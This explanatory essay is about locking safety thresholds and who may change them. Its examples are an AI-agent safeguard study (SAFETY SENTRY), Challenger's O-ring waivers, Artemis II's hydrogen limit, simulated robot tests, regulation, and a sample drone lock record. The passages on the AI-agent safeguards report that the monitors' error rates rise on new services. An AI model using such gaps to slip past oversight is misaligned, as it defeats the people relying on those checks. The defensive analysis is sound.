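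The usual protection is to choose the threshold on one set of cases, freeze it, and test it once on another. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a program that allows, refuses or asks a person about each action an AI agent proposes to take in office software. Its threshold determines how confident the program must be to go ahead without asking. The main results use a threshold of 0.68, chosen because it gave the lowest sum of two error rates on the test set itself. As a check, Chen and colleagues applied the same rule to separate development data, which gave 0.65. They then froze that value and tested it once on each of two test sets.

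| Threshold | Test set | Asked when it should have gone ahead | Went ahead when it should have asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | Familiar services | 5.05% | 4.96% |
| 0.65 | Familiar services | 4.63% | 5.12% |
| 0.68 | New email service | 16.49% | 7.69% |
| 0.65 | New email service | 13.95% | 9.68% |

The results on familiar services barely changed, so choosing 0.68 on the test set probably did little harm there. However, the second run also seems to have used a slightly different model, because the share of harmful actions that the program refuses moved from 92.68% to 92.65%, and that share doesn't depend on the threshold. Freezing the threshold didn't protect the program from new conditions, since both error rates were much higher on the email service.

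A team that changes its threshold because of a test result needs new cases for the next test. *CareGraph* (2026), which covers software that finds trends in people's health data, froze a threshold at 0.08 before testing on a replacement set. The team should also record which cases it used to set the threshold. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026), a study of harmful conversations with chatbots, the selected model's threshold was 0.445 when the researchers compared designs and 0.6451 in the final test, because they fixed the two separately.

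Testing a threshold on separate cases doesn't make it accurate. *NEXUS* (2026), which describes another safeguard for AI agents, chose its thresholds on 63 cases and reported results only on 128 others. Even if a trigger made no mistakes in 63 cases, its true error rate could be nearly 5%.

### Challenger and the missing temperature limit

Before a rocket launch, the team checks its launch commit criteria, which are preset limits on weather, pressures and other conditions. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 involved a limit that managers repeatedly waived and the lack of another limit.

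Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's two solid rocket boosters. In July 1985, after engineers found erosion on a backup O-ring from an earlier flight, NASA placed a launch constraint on later flights. The Presidential Commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, had regularly waived such constraints, including six times in a row before the accident. The senior managers who approved Challenger's last flight didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

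The evening before the launch, the forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended not launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any previous flight. Their evidence was incomplete. A lot of hot gas had leaked past O-rings on the 53°F flight, but some had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C), and the engineer Roger Boisjoly admitted he couldn't quantify the risk.

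Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch commit criterion for joint temperature, and that Thiokol wanted to create one "on the eve of launch" after 24 successful flights. He added that a limit of 53°F might delay the launch until April. After a half-hour break, Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

Past success supports a set of limits only in the conditions where it happened, and none of the 24 flights had been so cold. Mulloy's objection to a late change in the rules is therefore a weak argument for locking. Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, when they normally had to prove it was safe. They couldn't do that with so little data. Once a system leaves its declared conditions, the people who want to proceed should have to supply evidence that it is safe.

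One of the existing limits did not protect the seals because it applied to the wrong quantity. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, understood that the motor was qualified only down to 40°F (4°C). Mulloy replied that this figure referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F (13°C). McDonald pointed out that such a large mass of propellant insulates itself, so even hours of extreme cold would change its average temperature by only a few degrees.

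The written criteria also affected who heard about the problem. Because the launch broke no criterion, Mulloy considered the O-rings a matter for his own level of management. He phoned the shuttle programme's manager that night about rough weather where ships would recover the boosters, but he didn't mention the dispute with Thiokol. The weather did exceed a written limit, but the limit was only advisory and the manager decided to go ahead. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the senior managers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

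The sociologist Diane Vaughan later studied three supposed rule violations in the case and concluded that managers had followed NASA's rules, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. If she is right, stricter obedience wouldn't have been enough, because the procedure for granting waivers was too weak.

### A hydrogen limit that stopped a countdown

NASA's Artemis II Moon rocket leaked hydrogen from a fuel connection during a rehearsal in February 2026. According to AmericaSpace's *What Happened at Artemis-2 Wet Dress Rehearsal, and What is Next* (2026), the leak measured 12% to 14% during fuelling, below the 16% cut-off. The leak rose quickly when the team pressurised the tank. Dinner (2026), in *NASA had 3 years to fix fuel leaks*, reports that the ground computer stopped the countdown with 5 minutes 15 seconds left and that NASA gave up its February launch dates.

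NASA responded by working on the hardware. Technicians replaced two seals (NASA, 2026), and Aerospace America's *NASA tests redesigned SLS fitting meant to prevent hydrogen leaks* (2026) describes a new two-seal design for the next mission. The limit was easier to respect than a temperature limit would have been in 1986, because this was a rehearsal and a computer stopped the countdown.

NASA revised or added the 16% limit after Artemis I, according to Axios' *Fuel leak pushes NASA's Artemis II launch* (2026). Leaks had delayed that mission too, so the agency had a reason to prefer a generous limit. But the launch director told reporters that the number came from experiments by an outside agency, which found that hydrogen wouldn't ignite at 16%, Aerospace America reported. The safety margin depends on the concentration at which it does ignite.

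Artemis II forecasters also had to tell the launch director about any hazard that the written weather limits didn't cover, according to *Meteorological criteria for the transfer and launch of the Artemis II mission*. One of those limits kept the rocket from moving to the pad if the chance of lightning within 20 nautical miles was above 10%. A similar reporting rule in 1986 would have taken the O-ring dispute to someone above Mulloy.

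### The case against locking

Locking a threshold keeps it in place even if it was a mistake. If the wet season never comes, the drone's threshold of 0.43 loses 0.20 units more per landing decision than the best threshold would. Over 10,000 decisions, that adds up to 2,000 units, the same loss as from two damaging landings.

In *When Does Test-Time Physical Diagnosis Pay?*, Zhang (2026) tested simulated robots that try to work out what has changed in their surroundings before they act. Zhang registered most of the pass criteria before the runs they judged, and disclosed the exceptions. The task for a robot called Ant would pass only if no single strategy was best in more than 85% of cases, because otherwise the robot would gain little by choosing between strategies. One strategy was best in 97 of 112 cases, or 86.6%, so the task failed. But 16 of those cases came from a change in friction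 that made no difference to any strategy. Without them the share was 84.4%, which would have passed.

Another robot had to reach an average score of 400 before the study could continue. Its averages at three stages of training were 363, 272 and 389, so the investigation of that robot ended. Most test runs scored about 190, but one or two in every ten came close to 950, so few runs scored near the average. Zhang let both failures stand and published the details so readers can judge the criteria for themselves.

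Conditions can also move away from those used to set a locked threshold. Zhang froze a program that chose between two strategies and tested it on three physical changes that were absent from its training. It chose correctly in 81 of 96 cases, but all 15 errors were among the 30 cases in which only the most detailed sensor record contained the answer. The program made the same choice in all 30. Values in those records were up to 28,806 standard deviations from the training average, compared with about 10 at most during training. An automatic check on input ranges could have revealed the problem without waiting for any errors.

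### Locking a number, a rule or a procedure

The drone's team can lock the number 0.43. Anyone can then compare the value on the drone with the value on paper, but the number stays the same when better information arrives.

Instead of locking the number, the team can lock the rule that produced it, which is to choose the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret across the declared conditions. If ground surveys showed that at most one site in 200 is unsafe, rather than one in 100, the rule would raise the threshold to 0.69, and needless diversions would fall from 33% to 25% of safe sites. A rule also suits a system with several uses, because the best threshold can differ between them. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the threshold that best balanced the two errors ranged from 0.38 for a customer-support service to 0.78 for a password manager.

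When a rule sets the threshold, bad data can move the threshold without anyone deciding to move it, as can also happen with online adaptation. The team can limit this risk by locking a range for the result, for example 0.3 to 0.7, and requiring a review if the rule gives a value outside it.

A locked procedure for changing the number or the rule names who can propose and approve a change, what evidence they need and which tests they must repeat. Without one, a team that has locked a number will eventually face a good reason to change it and have to invent a procedure under pressure, as NASA and Thiokol did in 1986.

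An autonomous flight termination system is a computer on a rocket that ends the flight if the rocket becomes dangerous. It combines a fixed program with rules that engineers load before each mission, such as a line on the map that the rocket's predicted impact point must not cross. The rules must also cover what happens if the computer loses track of the rocket's position. Because the rules are separate from the program, reviewers can check a short file for each flight instead of all the software.

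Even a correct threshold cannot make up for a fallback that fails or acts too slowly. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the flight termination system fired its explosives, but Elon Musk said the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up.

### What to freeze with the threshold

A threshold of 0.43 is meaningful only for the model it was set for. Suppose the team retrains the drone's model and every score comes out half as large. The new model ranks sites exactly as well as the old one, but a threshold of 0.43 now has the effect that 0.86 had before. If the average scores of safe and unsafe sites differ by 2 on the old scale, the share of unsafe sites the model misses rises from 5.8% to 12.7%.

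Changing how the software resizes or smooths camera images can have a similar effect without any retraining. The team should therefore freeze the model version, image processing and sensor settings along with the threshold, and record a digital fingerprint of the files so that anyone can detect a change.

The fallback should be locked along with the threshold, because the threshold depends on the loss from a diversion and how often diversions work. The declared conditions and the pass criteria should be locked too. Locking the threshold achieves very little if the operator can relax the regret limit from 0.25 to 1 after a bad result.

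*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists changes that can invalidate a safety claim, including retraining, firmware updates, recalibrated sensors, new payloads, new users and newly discovered hazards. It recommends analysing the effect of each safety-relevant change and repeating the tests it affects. A small change may need only a few tests, while a change to the robot's body or core behaviour may require re-evaluating the whole system. This is more practical than repeating every test after every update, but it relies on correctly predicting what a change will affect.

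### What regulators require when a safety setting changes

The US Food and Drug Administration accepts a form of locked procedure for medical software that uses AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan could allow a new alarm threshold for a heart monitor if the monitor still meets stated error limits on fresh patient data.

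The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, but if the system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment don't count as substantial. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so a company has to check which dates apply to its product. The Act leaves most requirements for cars and drones to the EU's vehicle and aviation laws.

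UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU applies, requires car manufacturers to assess before a software update whether it affects any approved system or the parameters behind its approval. If the update changes those parameters, the manufacturer has to go back to the approval authority.

American federal regulation has traditionally relied on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles and recall them if a defect appears. This system allows quick repairs, but outsiders might not examine a new setting until it is on the road, as with Waymo's first construction-zone update.

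American and European aviation regulators class a change to an approved design as major if it appreciably affects the aircraft's airworthiness. Many commercial drones in Europe instead fly under an operational authorisation, and their operators must apply to update it if they significantly change the operation or the safety measures it lists. If the illustrative drone's authorisation relied on its landing trigger, raising the threshold would probably count as such a change.

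### A lock record for the drone

The record below fits on one page. Its figures come from the illustrative sweep, and the people, site types and review dates are also invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Divert at a score of 0.43 or higher. Divert if there is no score. |
| Reason | Smallest worst regret over the base case and the wet season, with a needless diversion costing 1 unit and an unsafe landing 1,000. |
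| Frozen with it | Model version, image processing, camera and altimeter settings, with a fingerprint of each file. |
| Fallback | Fly to a surveyed pad. At most 7 drones operate at once, because the pads can take 15 arrivals an hour. |
| Declared conditions | Grass, gravel and bare soil. Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 sites unsafe. Gap between average scores of 2 to 3. |
| Ranges tested | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50 sites unsafe. Gap of 1 to 3. |
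| Pass criteria | In all declared conditions, regret of at most 0.25 and average loss below 1. |
| Result | Worst regret 0.20 and worst average loss 0.91. |
| Known failures | Regret of 0.69 with a gap of 2 and 1 in 50 sites unsafe. Regret of 0.87 with a gap of 1.5 and 1 in 100 unsafe. The camera cannot detect thin ice. |
| Who may change it | The safety engineer proposes a change and a reviewer outside the flight team approves it. The flight manager may ground drones but may not raise the threshold. |
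| What reopens it | A new site type. Any change to a frozen item. Diversions outside 27% to 40% in a block of 500 decisions. An average score below 2.2 in the quarterly check of 100 known unsafe sites. Surveys that find more than 1 in 100 sites unsafe. Any damaging landing. |
| Expiry | Twelve months after signing. |

Seven drones make 14 landings an hour, so the pads have room even if every drone diverts. The entry for new site types covers changes like ispace's decision to move Hakuto-R's landing from a plain to a crater.

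The drone should divert in 33% to 34% of decisions throughout the declared conditions. The alarm band is wide enough that, if decisions are independent, a block of 500 will fall outside it by chance only about once in 500 blocks. If the scores of safe sites rise by 0.3, diversions rise to about 45%, and the next full block will almost certainly reopen the lock. A fall in diversions also matters, because it may mean that all the scores have dropped and the drone is landing on more unsafe sites.

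The band can't detect a drop that affects only the scores of unsafe sites, because those sites are rare. Even if one site in 100 is unsafe and the gap falls from 3 to 1, the overall diversion rate changes by only about 0.3 percentage points. The record therefore includes a quarterly check in which the drone flies over 100 sites that ground staff know are unsafe. If the true average score of unsafe sites has fallen to 2, this check has about a 98% chance of reopening the lock.

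Reopening the lock doesn't have to change the threshold. Even a good trigger misses some hazards, so after a damaging landing, for example, the reviewer may find that the trigger worked as expected. In the worst declared conditions, the drone is expected to land on unsafe ground about once in 1,700 decisions.

### Emergency changes

The safest quick response is usually to restrict the operation by grounding drones or closing a region. Changing the threshold is riskier, even when the change looks cautious. For example, if the flight manager lowers it during heavy rain, more drones divert at once and may fill the pads.

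Sometimes the threshold should rise in an emergency. Suppose a drone is already in the air, the pads are nearly full, and diverting carries a 1-in-20 chance of losing the drone, which would be a loss of 1,000 units. The expected loss from diverting is then 51 units instead of 1. By the formula C/(eL), the drone should divert only if the site has at least a 5.1% chance of being unsafe, which corresponds to a score of about 2.8 in the base case. The team can foresee full pads, so it should write this exception into the locked rule before the first flight.

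In an unforeseen emergency, the procedure can let one named person approve an exception for a single flight. That person should write down the reason before the flight and tell the outside reviewer the same day. The exception should expire when the flight ends, and a second request for the same reason should reopen the threshold. Under this rule, the first repeat of the O-ring waiver would have started a review.

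### Telling a justified revision from a convenient one

Timing alone doesn't show whether a revision is justified. After seeing a simulated walking robot's commands exceed their allowed range more than 5% of the time, Zhang added a 5% limit on how often they could do so. The robot then failed, with 19% to 22% of its commands cut off at the boundary. The added limit made passing harder, and Zhang disclosed it, so it gives little reason for suspicion. SpaceX likewise made more work for itself by lowering Starlink's threshold.

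A change that makes passing easier needs stronger evidence. Leaving out the 16 irrelevant friction cases for Ant is reasonable, but Zhang discovered the effect after the task had failed. The fair way to use the discovery is to record the failure, correct the criterion and run the test again on new cases.

Reviewers can ask whether the team would have accepted equally good evidence for a change in the other direction. NASA's hydrogen tests do well by this standard, because ignition at 16% would have been just as strong a reason for a lower limit. The Challenger meeting does badly, because managers treated a leak at 75°F as a reason to doubt that cold mattered but didn't treat the lack of any flight below 53°F as a reason to doubt that the launch was safe.

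Results close to a limit are especially tempting to reinterpret. In Zhang's tests of the walking robot, choosing the best strategy for each situation had to improve the score by at least 0.05, and the measured improvement was 0.04955. The uncertainty ran from 0.030 to 0.070, so the true value could have been on either side of the limit. Rounding up to 0.05 would count this uncertain result as a pass. A team in this position can instead collect more data under the same limit, preferably in an amount it fixed beforehand.

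Small revisions can also add up. Suppose the drone's operator raises the threshold by 0.1 five times, each time with a plausible reason. With a gap of 2, each step adds only one or two percentage points to the share of unsafe sites missed, but together the five steps raise it from 5.8% to 14.2%. The reviewer should therefore compare every proposed value with the original 0.43 as well as with the latest one.
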